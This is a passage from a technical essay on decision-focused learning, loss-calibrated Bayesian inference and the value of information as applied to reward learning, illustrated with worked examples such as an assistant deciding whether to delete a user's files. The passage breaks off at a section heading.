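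The derivation starts with the decision loss. Every decision the solver might choose has the same predicted cost, ĉ·w*(ĉ), because they are all tied for best. Subtracting 2ĉ·w from the decision's true cost and adding 2ĉ·w*(ĉ) therefore changes nothing. Taking the maximum over all possible decisions w, instead of only those that look best, can't lower the total. Replacing w*(ĉ) in the added term with the truly best decision, w*(c), can't lower it either, because the predicted cost of w*(c) is at least that of the decision that looks best.

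SPO+ is therefore never below the decision loss. It is also convex in the predictions, which means that it has no local dips where gradient descent could get stuck. If p is the prediction for the better route and q the prediction for the worse one, the formula for two routes reduces to

L₊ = max(0, 1 + 2(p − q)).

Model A scores 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, and lowering p by 0.1 reduces the score to 1.6. The loss reaches zero once the better route is predicted to be cheaper by at least 0.5, half the true difference. Model B predicts a much larger difference than that, so it scores 0. With the third route included, Model A still scores 1.8 but Model B scores 7, so the surrogate reverses their order, as regret does.

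Computing the gradient takes one extra call to the solver, which finds the best decision for the costs 2ĉ − c. For Model A those costs are 12.4 and 10.6, so the solver picks the worse route. The update then lowers the predicted cost of the better route and raises that of the worse one.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ also minimises the decision loss when the distribution of costs is fully known, continuous and symmetric about its mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extends this result by bounding how far a model's decision loss can be from the lowest possible when its SPO+ loss is near the minimum. Researchers still use SPO+, for example in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026).

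Another remedy is to change the optimisation problem so that its solution moves smoothly, and then differentiate through the optimiser. Let the solver divide its trips between the two routes, with a share x on the better one, and add a penalty of x² + (1 − x)² for relying on one route. The best share is then

x = ½ − (p − q)/4,

cut off at 0 and 1. With Model A's predictions x is 0.4, which gives an average regret of 0.6. Lowering p by 0.1 raises x to 0.425 and cuts the regret to 0.575, so training has a gradient to follow. The drawback is that the solver now works on a slightly different problem. Even with perfect predictions of 10 and 11, it would send a quarter of the trips down the worse route.

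A designer can also smooth the loss itself by averaging it over random noise in the predictions. If each of Model A's predictions gets independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the solver takes the worse route 61% of the time. The average loss is then 0.61, and it falls gradually as p falls. In *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates*, Signorelli and Lombardi (2025) point out that more noise gives a stronger gradient but can move the minimum. They also stress how much computation training takes, since a straightforward method solves an optimisation problem for every example on every pass through the data. Their method learns a fast approximation of the smoothed loss for each example and calls the solver only where the approximation is uncertain.

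### When it beats ordinary estimation

Elmachtoub and Grigas found that the benefit of decision-focused training generally grew as the model became less able to match the truth. In their shortest-path tests, a linear model trained with SPO+ beat a random forest, a much more flexible model, even when the true relationship was far from linear. But a loss function that responds only to decisions leaves some of the information in the data unused, so whether it is worth using depends on how closely the model can match the truth.

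*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches mathematically. Somebody has to make a decision whose cost depends on a random quantity, such as tomorrow's demand. They have n independent observations of that quantity and a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. Ordinary estimation picks the θ that makes the observations most probable, then finds the best decision for that θ. Integrated training picks the θ whose best decision would have cost the least on the observations.

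If the model family contains the true distribution, ordinary estimation does better than integrated training. Regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n under both methods, where n is the sample size, so the comparison uses the distribution of n times the regret as n grows. In that limit, this scaled regret is no more likely to exceed any given threshold under ordinary estimation than under integrated training, which is a stronger result than a lower average.

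The reason is that regret is flat near the best decision. If θ₀ is the true parameter and H is the curvature of the expected cost there, then for a single parameter

regret ≈ ½ H (θ − θ₀)².

The method with the smallest errors in θ therefore has the smallest regret, whatever the decision. When there is a lot of data, the ordinary estimate has the smallest possible variance (the Cramér–Rao bound).

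The proof assumes a unique best parameter, costs and decisions that vary smoothly with it, positive curvature at the best decision, and nearly exact optimisation. A choice between two routes doesn't vary smoothly, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Elmachtoub and colleagues cite a finding by Hu, Kallus and Mao that, for linear costs, ordinary estimation can reduce regret much faster when the model family is right.

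If the model family doesn't contain the truth, the ranking of the methods reverses. Regret no longer shrinks to zero, however much data there is. Integrated training approaches the lowest regret that any model in the family can achieve, while ordinary estimation approaches the regret of the model that best fits the data, which is at least as high.

For example, a shop may have to order stock before it knows the demand. If each unsold unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 5, the best order is the amount that covers demand five times in six. That is about 3.97 units if demand is normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shop's model wrongly fixes the standard deviation at 5 and learns only the mean, ordinary estimation gets the mean right but leads the shop to order about 7.84 units. Integrated training settles on an absurd mean of about −0.87, but this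 offsets the error in the standard deviation, so the shop orders 3.97 units.

Elmachtoub and colleagues ran this problem with five products and between 10 and 50 observations, repeating each test 50 times. True demand for product j had a mean of 3j and a standard deviation of 1. The wrong model used standard deviations that fell from 5 for product 1 to 1 for product 5, with one unknown parameter setting all the means. Ordinary estimation had the lowest regret when the model's standard deviations were right and the highest when they were wrong. This held at every sample size, and the methods ranked the same way in an investment problem. When the team moved the standard deviations from right to wrong in steps, the ranking changed gradually.

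The 2023 theorems can't explain a gradual change, because under them the advantage can switch as soon as the model family is even slightly wrong. The sequel, *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025), by Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, splits regret into parts by how fast each shrinks with more data.

| Part of the regret | Integrated training | Ordinary estimation |
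|---|---|---|
| Constant | κ, the lowest the family allows | κ + δ |
| Shrinks like 1/√n | None | Random, averaging zero |
| Shrinks like 1/n | Larger if the family is nearly right | Smaller if the family is nearly right |

Here δ is the extra regret from using the parameter that fits the data best instead of the one that leads to the best decisions. B₀ measures how much the truth and the nearest members of the family differ in their variances and curvatures. If B₀ is small enough, ordinary estimation keeps its advantage in the 1/n part.

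With plenty of data, even a small δ favours integrated training, because the advantage of ordinary estimation shrinks as data grows while δ stays the same. When the model is nearly right and data is limited, ordinary estimation can still do better, mainly by making very large regrets less likely. These results also require smoothness, including curvature that doesn't change abruptly.

The comparison is less clear for reward models. A large neural network can represent almost any reward function, which favours ordinary estimation, but the Bradley–Terry formula can still misdescribe the mistakes people make. Signorelli and Lombardi add that when costs are linear, decision-focused learning loses its advantage if a model can predict the expected values accurately. Returns are linear in rewards, so decision-focused reward learning has an advantage only if reward models can't predict the expected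 rewards accurately everywhere that matters, which is likely when feedback is scarce.

### Decisions in sequence

A policy makes many decisions, each of which affects the situations that come next. Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, train a model to predict the rewards and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process from information about the case at hand. They turn the search for the best policy into a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem, by choosing the discounted visits d(s, a) directly:

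maximise Σ₍s,a₎ d(s, a) r(s, a),

subject to Σₐ d(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ₍s′,a′₎ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′) for every s, with no d(s, a) below zero.

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in situation s. The constraint requires the visits to each situation to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Dividing the visits to each situation-action pair by the total visits to its situation gives the policy's probability of taking that action there.

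The solution to this programme is again a corner, where the policy takes a single action in each situation. If only the predicted rewards change, the solution stays at the same corner until another policy looks better, so the gradient is zero. If the predicted transition probabilities change, the corner moves, because the same policy reaches each situation a different number of times. Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for this movement that requires solving a system with one equation per situation, where an earlier method needed one per pair of situation and action. Their inventory task has 36 stock levels and 31 possible orders, so it needs 36 equations instead of 1,116.

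The formula gives a gradient for predictions about how the world works but not for predictions about what people want, so a version that learned only rewards would still need a surrogate or some kind of smoothing.

Another problem with using the predicted transitions is that the programme may choose visits that are possible in the predicted world but impossible in the real one. These visits can appear to earn more than any real policy could. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty for visits that break the true constraints and prove that the true parameters then minimise the loss. To make the jumps between corners less abrupt, they also solve several versions of the programme with randomly combined constraints and average the answers. A further version groups similar situations to make the programme smaller.

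The differences were large on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. The numbers are approximate averages over ten runs.

| Method | Regret on CartPole |
|---|---|
| Two stages | 45 |
| Linear programme alone | 24 |
| Earlier decision-focused method | 10 |
| Linear programme with averaging | 9 |
| Linear programme with averaging and grouping | 3 |

The grouped version also trained 7.5 times faster than the earlier decision-focused method. In the inventory task, the gain over the two-stage method was modest because that method already did well. In a third task, a robot had to cross a grid beside a cliff, with icy patches that depended on the weather. The linear programme alone helped only a little. The grouped version did better, even when the test weather differed from the training weather.

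### Training a reward model without the true reward

The decision loss requires the true rewards, which Zhao and colleagues included in the training data for their experiments. Reward learning must use a substitute for them.

A recorded comparison shows the correct choice in one small decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that classifying items into two classes is a special case of their framework, where the decision loss counts errors and SPO+ becomes the hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers. Predicting which of two answers a person prefers is also a two-class problem, and the usual training penalty, −log σ of the difference in scores, is a smooth substitute for counting errors. In that sense ordinary reward models already learn from a decision, but it is the one the person giving feedback made rather than the one the policy faces.

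Where the truth about policies is missing, a designer can train on an estimate of it. Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT²*, do this for digital twins, which are simulators that learn from data about a real system, such as a patient with diabetes. A doctor might use one to choose between treatment plans. The paper proves that if no available simulator matches reality exactly, the one with the smallest prediction error will rank some set of policies wrongly under some reward function. Nobody can try every plan on the patient to find the true ranking, so the method estimates each policy's return J from past records. It then trains the simulator, whose own estimates are Ĵ, on a mixture of its usual prediction error and a ranking loss:

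ranking loss = 1 − average over pairs of tanh((Jᵢ − Jⱼ)/α) × tanh((Ĵᵢ − Ĵⱼ)/α).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how sharply it changes. A pair of policies lowers the loss when the simulator ranks the two in the same order as the estimates do. Pairs with nearly equal returns hardly affect the loss, which suits a decision-maker because choosing the worse policy would reduce the return only slightly. Across a set of simulated control tasks, the method cut regret by more than half while raising squared error by 17%. It also improved the ranking of policies not used in training.

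The estimates of J also have errors, though Amad and van der Schaar argue that these tend to cancel when the method compares two policies. A more serious obstacle to using the method for reward learning is that it assumes a known reward function. The estimates substitute for experiments that nobody ran, but they don't measure what people want.

Two-level methods train the reward model partly on how it affects behaviour, but still use human answers as the final test. At the inner level, the system learns to act under the current reward model. At the outer level, training adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting behaviour agrees with people's preferences.

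In *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), by Liu, Bai and colleagues, the inner level trains a policy and a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking a given action and then following the policy. The outer level adjusts the reward model so that the Q-function predicts the recorded preferences well. This tests what the system has learned from the rewards, including their long-term consequences, and not only the rewards themselves.

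*PARL* (2023), by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, addresses the fact that the policy affects which behaviour people get to judge. Let φ stand for the parameters of the reward model, and π*(φ) for the policy with the highest return under it. When the feedback consists of comparisons, the outer level chooses φ to

minimise the average of −log P(the person's choice, according to φ), over pairs of behaviours produced by π*(φ).

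Changing φ affects this average through both the scores and the policy's behaviour. Ordinary training treats the comparisons as a fixed set and ignores the effect on behaviour, while PARL includes that effect in the gradient.

Neither method minimises regret. The outer level rewards agreement with people's answers, and those answers may not cover the better policy. If the robot that undervalued the apple learned only from comparisons between its own trips, which all go to the corn, its reward model could predict every answer correctly without fixing the error. PARL's objective may also have a loophole. The average falls when the reward model predicts people's choices better, but it can also fall when the policy moves to behaviour whose comparisons are easier to predict, even if people like that behaviour less.

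A designer who wants to minimise regret itself has to specify which reward functions might be the true one. If the feedback is consistent with several candidates, the designer can calculate the decision loss under each and average the losses, weighting each by the candidate's probability.

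## Loss-calibrated inference: approximating beliefs so that decisions come out right

Averaging the decision loss over candidate reward functions requires a probability for each candidate. Bayes' rule takes the *prior*, the probabilities held before any feedback, multiplies each by how likely the feedback would be if that candidate were true, and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the *posterior*. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large neural network, so engineers use a simpler approximation. *Loss-calibrated inference* is a family of methods for choosing that approximation to suit a particular decision.

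### An exact posterior is enough for every decision

Let θ be whatever is unknown, p(θ) its posterior, and U(θ, h) the utility of decision h if θ is true. The best decision is the one with the highest expected utility,

G(h) = Σ₍θ₎ p(θ) U(θ, h).

The exact posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so it stays the same when the utilities change. It is enough to find the best choice in any decision about θ, and concentrating accuracy on one decision would gain nothing.

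In *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011) trace the usual practice of working out beliefs before decisions to this independence. They argue that the practice can fail when the posterior is approximate, because a general-purpose method may leave out the part of the posterior that matters for the decision.

Suppose an assistant is clearing disk space. Its posterior gives a 95% probability that the user does not mind losing certain files and a 5% probability that the user minds greatly. Deleting the files is worth 10 in the first case and −1000 in the second, while keeping them is worth 0. The expected utility of deleting is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1000 = −40.5, so the assistant should keep the files.

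Now suppose the assistant can store only a simplified belief q. *Variational inference*, a common approximation method, picks the q from some simple family that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(q‖p) = Σ₍θ₎ q(θ) log[q(θ)/p(θ)],

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If q can hold only one possibility, dropping the 5% gives a divergence of log(1/0.95), about 0.05 nats, and dropping the 95% gives log(1/0.05), about 3 nats. Variational inference therefore drops the 5%, and the assistant deletes the files.

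| Probability given to "minds greatly" | Divergence from the exact posterior | Apparent utility of deleting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (exact) | 0 | −40.5 | Keep |
| 0% | 0.05 | 10 | Delete |
| 20% | 0.14 | −192 | Keep |
| 100% | 3.00 | −1000 | Keep |

The approximation that leads to the wrong decision has the smallest divergence of the three. The divergence weights each possibility by q, so a possibility that q omits adds nothing to the sum, however much is at stake in it. A single reward model has a similar weakness because it omits less likely alternatives.

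### Fitting the approximation to the decision

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues judge an approximation by the expected utility it loses. If h_p is the best decision under the exact posterior and h_q the best under q, the loss is

d(p, q) = G(h_p) − G(h_q).

This is regret measured against the exact posterior instead of the true reward function. By this measure, the 20% and 100% beliefs in the table are both perfect. The reversed divergence, KL(p‖q), is the special case of d in which the decision is to report a probability distribution and the score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth.

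Minimising d directly would require G, which is hard to compute for the same reason as the posterior. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound on it. They first add a constant to all utilities to make them positive. They then multiply and divide by q inside the sum and use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

log G(h) = log Σ₍θ₎ q(θ) [p(θ)U(θ, h)/q(θ)] ≥ −KL(q‖p) + Σ₍θ₎ q(θ) log U(θ, h).

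The divergence term keeps q close to the posterior, and the other term favours combinations of beliefs and decisions that have high utility. The algorithm alternates between two steps. One step holds h fixed and picks the q closest to the *utility-weighted posterior*, which is p(θ)U(θ, h) rescaled to add up to one. The other holds q fixed and picks the h with the highest average log utility. The algorithm stops when the decision no longer changes, which usually took fewer than five rounds in the paper's experiments.

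The algorithm can still get the file example wrong. If we add 1000 to every utility, keeping the files is worth 1000 and deleting them is worth 1010 or 0. Suppose q can hold only one possibility and the algorithm starts from "keep". Both possibilities then have the same utility, so it picks the more probable one, "does not mind". Given that choice, deleting has the higher utility, so the algorithm switches to "delete" and stays there. The true values of log G are 6.87 for deleting and 6.91 for keeping, but the best lower bounds are 6.87 and 6.86. The order is reversed because the bound is exact for deleting but loose for keeping.

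The result also depends on the starting decision. When the current decision is to delete, the weighting multiplies the probability of "minds greatly" by a utility of zero, which removes the possibility that makes deletion a mistake. The algorithm then stays with deletion even if q can be any distribution. Adding 10,000 to the utilities instead of 1000 lets it switch away from deletion, because "minds greatly" keeps most of its weight.

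This constant does not change which decision is truly best, but it controls how strongly the utilities influence the approximation. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, show that the influence is greatest when the lowest utility is zero and vanishes as the constant grows, leaving ordinary variational inference. In the file example, a somewhat weaker influence helps more than the greatest one.

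### What the experiments found

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm on 100 synthetic classification problems, each with 15 training points. The loss for a missed positive was always 1, while the loss for a false alarm ranged from 1 down to 0.05. They compared the algorithm with the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the peak of the posterior, and with expectation propagation, which is based on the reversed divergence KL(p‖q). The scores below are for test points from the same range as the training points. A score of 0 means the decisions were as good as those from the exact posterior, and a score of 1 means they were the opposite every time.

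| Cost of a false alarm | Laplace | Loss-calibrated | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.38 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |
| 0.19 | 0.0099 | 0.0084 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.1891 | 0.1890 | 0.0033 |

Calibration helped a little when the two kinds of mistake had different losses, but hardly at all when the losses were most unequal. Expectation propagation, which ignores the losses, helped far more. If a better general approximation is feasible, it may improve decisions more than calibrating a poor one.

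Morais and Pillow (2022) extended loss calibration to expectation propagation in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*. The ordinary method replaces each data point's contribution with a simple factor and refits the factors in turn. Morais and Pillow add a factor for the utility, which affects how all the others are fitted.

They illustrate it with a nuclear reactor whose temperature is uncertain. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one at dangerous temperatures, and the best decision is to shut the reactor down. Bell curves fitted by variational inference, by its loss-calibrated version and by ordinary expectation propagation all lead the operator to leave it running. Only loss-calibrated expectation propagation puts enough probability on the dangerous temperatures. Loss-calibrated variational inference fails here much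 as it did with the files.

In their larger test, however, the difference between a calibrated method and its ordinary version was never statistically significant. This test varied the utilities and the range of the test points, with 20 simulated datasets per condition. A correct answer was worth 1 and a missed positive 0. On the score used above, calibration improved expectation propagation from 0.00010 to 0.00006 when a false alarm was worth 0.75, but worsened it from 0.00137 to 0.00180 when a false alarm was worth 0.95. Both variational methods scored 0.05 or worse throughout, so the choice of approximation again mattered much more than calibration.

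These tests involved choices between two classes, where an algorithm can try every decision. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues extended the method to decisions that can be any number, such as a forecast or an order quantity. They estimate expected utilities from random samples and adjust the decisions and the approximation together by gradient descent. Squared error has no upper limit, so adding a constant cannot make every utility positive. They instead scale the utilities by a high percentile of the losses from ordinary variational inference.

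In their main experiment, they predicted how often each of 1000 users of the music service Last.fm had listened to each of 100 artists. They trained on a random half of the entries and tested on the rest, using a squared loss and losses that penalise overestimates and underestimates differently. Calibration reduced the average loss by 1–4% but took about ten times as long as ordinary variational inference.

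In *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018) build calibration into neural network training by adding a penalty that depends on the utility, but they must approximate the posterior again whenever the utility changes. In *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) also object in principle, arguing that a belief should change because of new evidence, not because the stakes have changed. They leave the posterior alone and train a second network to correct its predictions, using examples that need no labels and the same kind of bound.

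They first tried this on ten small datasets with 90 negative and 10 positive training points, where missing a positive carried a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.1. The correction lowered the average loss under all three approximations, from 0.019 to 0.016, from 0.018 to 0.017 and from 0.021 to 0.018. These gains are small compared with the standard deviation across datasets, which was about 0.01. In a harder test with randomly rotated photographs, the system could refer an image to an expert for a fee. The corrected system had lower losses at every fee, and adjusting it to a new fee took much less computation than calibrating the posterior again. The correction therefore suits users who agree on the facts but differ in how much they would give up to avoid a mistake.

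### How much error a decision can tolerate

Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, measures how far a belief can move before the decision becomes unacceptable. The paper calls an approximation adequate if the resulting regret is within a chosen tolerance. The *failure radius* of a belief is the smallest divergence from it at which some other belief leads to an unacceptable decision.

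Deleting the files looks worthwhile when the probability of "minds greatly" falls below 10/1010, or about 1%. A belief at that threshold is 0.025 nats from the exact posterior, so any closer approximation is safe for this decision. The approximation that dropped the 5% was 0.05 nats away, twice the safe distance.

The safe distance depends on the decision, and so does the ranking of approximations. Plummer gives an example with four unknown quantities in two pairs, with correlations of 0.70 in one pair and 0.35 in the other. An approximation that keeps only the stronger correlation is 0.07 nats from the truth, and one that keeps only the weaker is 0.62 nats away. But for a decision that depends on the weakly correlated pair, the closer approximation has a regret of 0.12 and the more distant one has none.

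Another approach is to keep an ordinary approximation and correct its bias when evaluating decisions. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) does this with importance sampling, which draws samples from q and weights each one by p/q. If q gave "minds greatly" a probability of 0.1%, about one sample in a thousand would include it, and a weight of 50 would restore its influence, though the correction would need many samples to be reliable. If q gave it no probability at all, no sample would include it, so weighting could not correct the error.

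### When the utility is the unknown

All these methods assume a known utility function. In reward learning, the belief is about the utility function itself. Calibration therefore looks circular, because deciding which parts of the belief to approximate carefully seems to require knowing what people want.

We can solve this problem by letting θ be the reward function. A policy's utility if θ is true is then its return under θ, which we can calculate for each candidate θ without knowing which one is true. In the file example, "does not mind" and "minds greatly" are already two candidate reward functions.

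Averaging is especially simple when the visits d(s, a) of each policy are known. Returns are linear in rewards, so a policy's average return over the candidates is

Σ₍θ₎ p(θ) Σ₍s,a₎ d(s, a) θ(s, a) = Σ₍s,a₎ d(s, a) r̄(s, a),

where r̄ is the posterior mean of the reward. For a choice with no further learning, the whole posterior can be compressed into a single reward function without any loss. But that function has to be the mean and not the best guess. The mean reward for deleting the files is −40.5, which neither candidate assigns, while the most probable candidate assigns 10.

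The result still depends on the prior. Suppose the assistant sees behaviour that is ten times as likely from a user who doesn't mind as from one who minds greatly. If its prior for "minds greatly" was 10%, the posterior is 1.1% and it keeps the files. If the prior was 5%, the posterior is 0.5% and it deletes them. A reward function left out of the candidates has a prior of zero, and no feedback can raise its probability.

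Averaging also requires all candidates to use the same scale. Boutilier points out in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (2003) that averaging expected utility a second time, over possible utility functions, leads to decisions that depend on how each function is represented. Suppose the food-collecting robot gives 60% probability to a candidate in which the apple's reward is 1 higher than the corn's, and 40% to one in which the corn's is 1 higher. On average, the apple is ahead by 0.2. Multiplying every reward in the second candidate by 10 changes none of that candidate's rankings, but it puts the corn ahead by 3.4. Feedback can settle the scale if people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula; otherwise the designer has to choose it.

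Loss calibration adds another difficulty, because comparisons don't determine the constant in a reward function. Adding a different constant to each candidate reward function leaves the best decision unchanged, as long as each constant adds the same amount to every policy's return. But it changes the utility-weighted posterior, so it can change which approximation the algorithm picks.

How much detail a belief needs also depends on which actions are available. An Alignment Forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, considers an agent that is unsure of its own utility function and must choose between an action with a certain outcome and one that could lead to many different worlds. The choice depends on only two numbers from each candidate utility function, its utility for the certain outcome and its average utility over the possible worlds. A belief that keeps only those numbers is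 enough to choose between these two actions, but not once a third is added.

Suppose the assistant stored the belief that the user certainly minds, which led to the right choice between deleting and keeping the files. Somebody then adds an archive, and moving the files there is worth 8 if the user doesn't mind and −20 if they do. Under the exact posterior, archiving has an expected utility of 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 20 = 6.6 and is the best choice. Under the stored belief, its expected utility is −20, so the assistant keeps the files and gives up 6.6 in expected utility.

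One response is to require accuracy for more decisions at once. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) requires a predictor's estimates of loss to be accurate across a class of loss functions and decision rules. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) tests whether the utility people expect from a classifier matches the utility they get. The belief that dropped the 5% would fail such a test, because it gives an expected utility of 10 when the actual average is −40.5. Applying the test to human values would require finding out how much each user minded.

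### Compressing a belief or training a predictor

Decision-focused learning trains a predictor on the decision loss, so it requires cases where the true costs are known. Loss-calibrated inference doesn't, because it is designed to reproduce the decisions of the exact posterior. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary: training on decision quality is meant to perform well on average over the datasets that might have arisen, while the Bayesian method is meant to make the best use of the one dataset at hand.

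*Action-BED* (2026) trains a network to output decisions directly, so it doesn't have to compute a posterior when a decision is needed. This saves computation while the task stays the same, but there is no separate belief to reuse if the utilities change.

Decision-focused training can compensate for a wrong model, as it did for the shop with the wrong standard deviation, because it checks decisions against real outcomes. Loss calibration instead inherits the errors of the posterior it approximates. If only one user in a thousand actually minded losing such files, deleting them would be worth about 9 on average, but an assistant perfectly calibrated to its 5% posterior would still keep them.

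## The value of information: when an answer is worth asking for

Decision-focused training and loss calibration both work with feedback that is already available. The assistant that was clearing disk space can also ask its user about the files. If it decides now, it keeps them, which is worth 0. If it asks first, there is a 95% chance that the user doesn't mind and the assistant can delete the files, which is worth 10. In the other 5% of cases, it keeps them. The average is 9.5, so the answer is worth 9.5 before anybody knows what it will be. If the user's time and trouble in answering amount to less than 9.5, the assistant should ask.

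This quantity is the *expected value of information*. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), used it to analyse the economics of sampling, and Ronald Howard gave a general account in a 1966 article, *Information Value Theory*. As before, let θ be whatever is unknown, h a decision and U(θ, h) its utility. If a question has possible answers e with probabilities P(e), then

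value of information = Σ₍e₎ P(e) maxₕ E[U(θ, h) | e] − maxₕ E[U(θ, h)].

The first term is the average result of deciding after hearing the answer, and the second is the result of deciding now. The burden of asking is then subtracted.

### Why a free answer never hurts an ideal reasoner

Let h₀ be the best decision on present beliefs. Suppose the reasoner hears the answer but chooses h₀ anyway. The expected utility of h₀, averaged over the possible answers, is the same as it was before, because the beliefs after each answer average out to the beliefs before. Choosing the best decision after each answer can't do worse than always choosing h₀, so the value of information is never negative. It is zero if h₀ remains a best choice whatever the answer.

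The result is usually named after I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967, but Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

Suppose a safe option is worth 5, and a risky one is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The risky option averages 4, so without more information the safe one is the better choice. Somebody who knew the outcome in advance would take the risky option 40% of the time and the safe one otherwise, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Perfect information is therefore worth 7 − 5 = 2. Now suppose the bad outcome is worth 6 instead of 0. The outcome is just as uncertain as before, but the risky option beats the safe one either way, so knowing the outcome in advance is worth nothing.

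Less reliable answers are worth less, and they can be worthless even when they are still well above chance. In the first version of the example, an adviser who is right 80% of the time correctly predicts the good outcome in 32% of cases, which contributes 3.2 to the expected value. The adviser predicts the bad outcome in 56% of cases, and taking the safe option then contributes 2.8. The total is 6, compared with 5 without the advice, so the advice is worth 1. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, a prediction of the good outcome raises its probability from 40% to 50%. At 50% the two options tie, so the advice is worth nothing, even though it changes the reasoner's beliefs.

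The value of perfect information equals the expected regret of deciding now. In the example, the safe option has a regret of 5 when the risky one would have yielded 10, which happens 40% of the time, so the expected regret is 0.4 × 5 = 2. No question can be worth more than this, so a system that can calculate its expected regret can use it to decide when to stop asking.

The proof assumes that asking does not alter the thing in question. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. The proof also assumes that the reasoner is confident it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose well. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes somebody choosing between a crime novel and a biography. They would enjoy the novel more, but not if they first found out who the villain was, so they would rather choose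 without that information.

### Asking people what they prefer

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied the idea to prenatal testing. The two tests in the model could detect chromosomal conditions such as Down's syndrome, but both increased the risk of miscarriage. The best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about each possible outcome, and the model had 108 outcomes. Clinicians often avoided the problem by using one set of utilities for everybody, so they recommended testing for all women over 35.

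Their method uses *standard gamble* questions, in which a person chooses between having an outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability s and the worst one otherwise. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, preferring the certain outcome means its utility is at least s. A traditional interviewer repeats the question with different values of s until the person switches, then starts again with the next outcome. Chajewska and colleagues instead start from a probability distribution over utilities, estimated from other people. At each step they ask the question with the highest value of information, and they stop when the expected regret of the current recommendation falls below a threshold.

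They also prove that the best s to ask about is always a point where two strategies are equally good. For example, suppose an outcome's utility is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the alternative is worth 0.6. Asking whether the utility is above 0.5 splits the possibilities in half and is worth 0.075. Asking whether it is above 0.6 is worth slightly more, 0.08, because the decision changes there. Asking whether it is above 0.2 is worth nothing.

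The team tested the method with the utilities of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study, using four-fifths of the women to estimate the distribution and simulating the answers of the rest. Utility was measured on a scale where the best and worst outcomes differ by 1. With a loose threshold, the method needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and its recommendations lost an average of 0.01 to 0.04 in utility. A stricter threshold took an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the average loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. Some individual losses were much larger, up to 0.28 with the loose threshold and 0.087 with the strict one.

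The questions were also fairly easy to answer. People answer least reliably when they are nearly indifferent, but the chosen gambles were on average 0.21 from the point of indifference. The opening question was 0.41 from it.

All this requires a believable distribution to start from. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, do without one. They keep only a set R of reward functions that fit the answers so far. If a policy has discounted visits d, its maximum regret is

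max over r in R and policies d′ of Σ₍s,a₎ (d′ − d) r,

and the system follows the policy for which this is lowest, the *minimax-regret* policy. This is different from pessimism. If one option is worth 5 and another is worth anything from 0 to 12, pessimism takes the 5. Minimax regret takes the other option, because the most it can lose by doing so is 5, while taking the safe option could lose 7.

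The questions have the form "is r(s, a) at least b?" Suppose the food-collecting robot knows only that the apple is worth between 1 and 4 and the corn between 0 and 3. The maximum regret is 2 for the apple route and 4 for the corn route, so the robot chooses the apple. If the user says the apple is worth at least 2.5, the maximum regret of that choice falls to 0.5. If the user then says the corn is worth less than 2.5, it falls to zero. The robot has proved that its route is better without learning either food's exact value or asking about cherries and pears.

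To choose a question, Regan and Boutilier multiply the width of each reward's remaining range by how often a policy visits it. They do this for two policies, the current one and the alternative that would cause the most regret, and ask about the reward with the largest product. They aim to learn the rewards only as precisely as an optimal or near-optimal policy requires. Each question needs only a yes or a no, but the answers have to be accurate, which is a lot to expect when people must judge a reward numerically.

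Good's result doesn't automatically hold for a system that works with a set of candidates instead of probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it fails for imprecise beliefs under plausible decision rules. Minimax regret keeps a weaker guarantee. A truthful answer only removes candidates from R, so it can't raise the lowest achievable maximum regret.

### Questions that are useful only together

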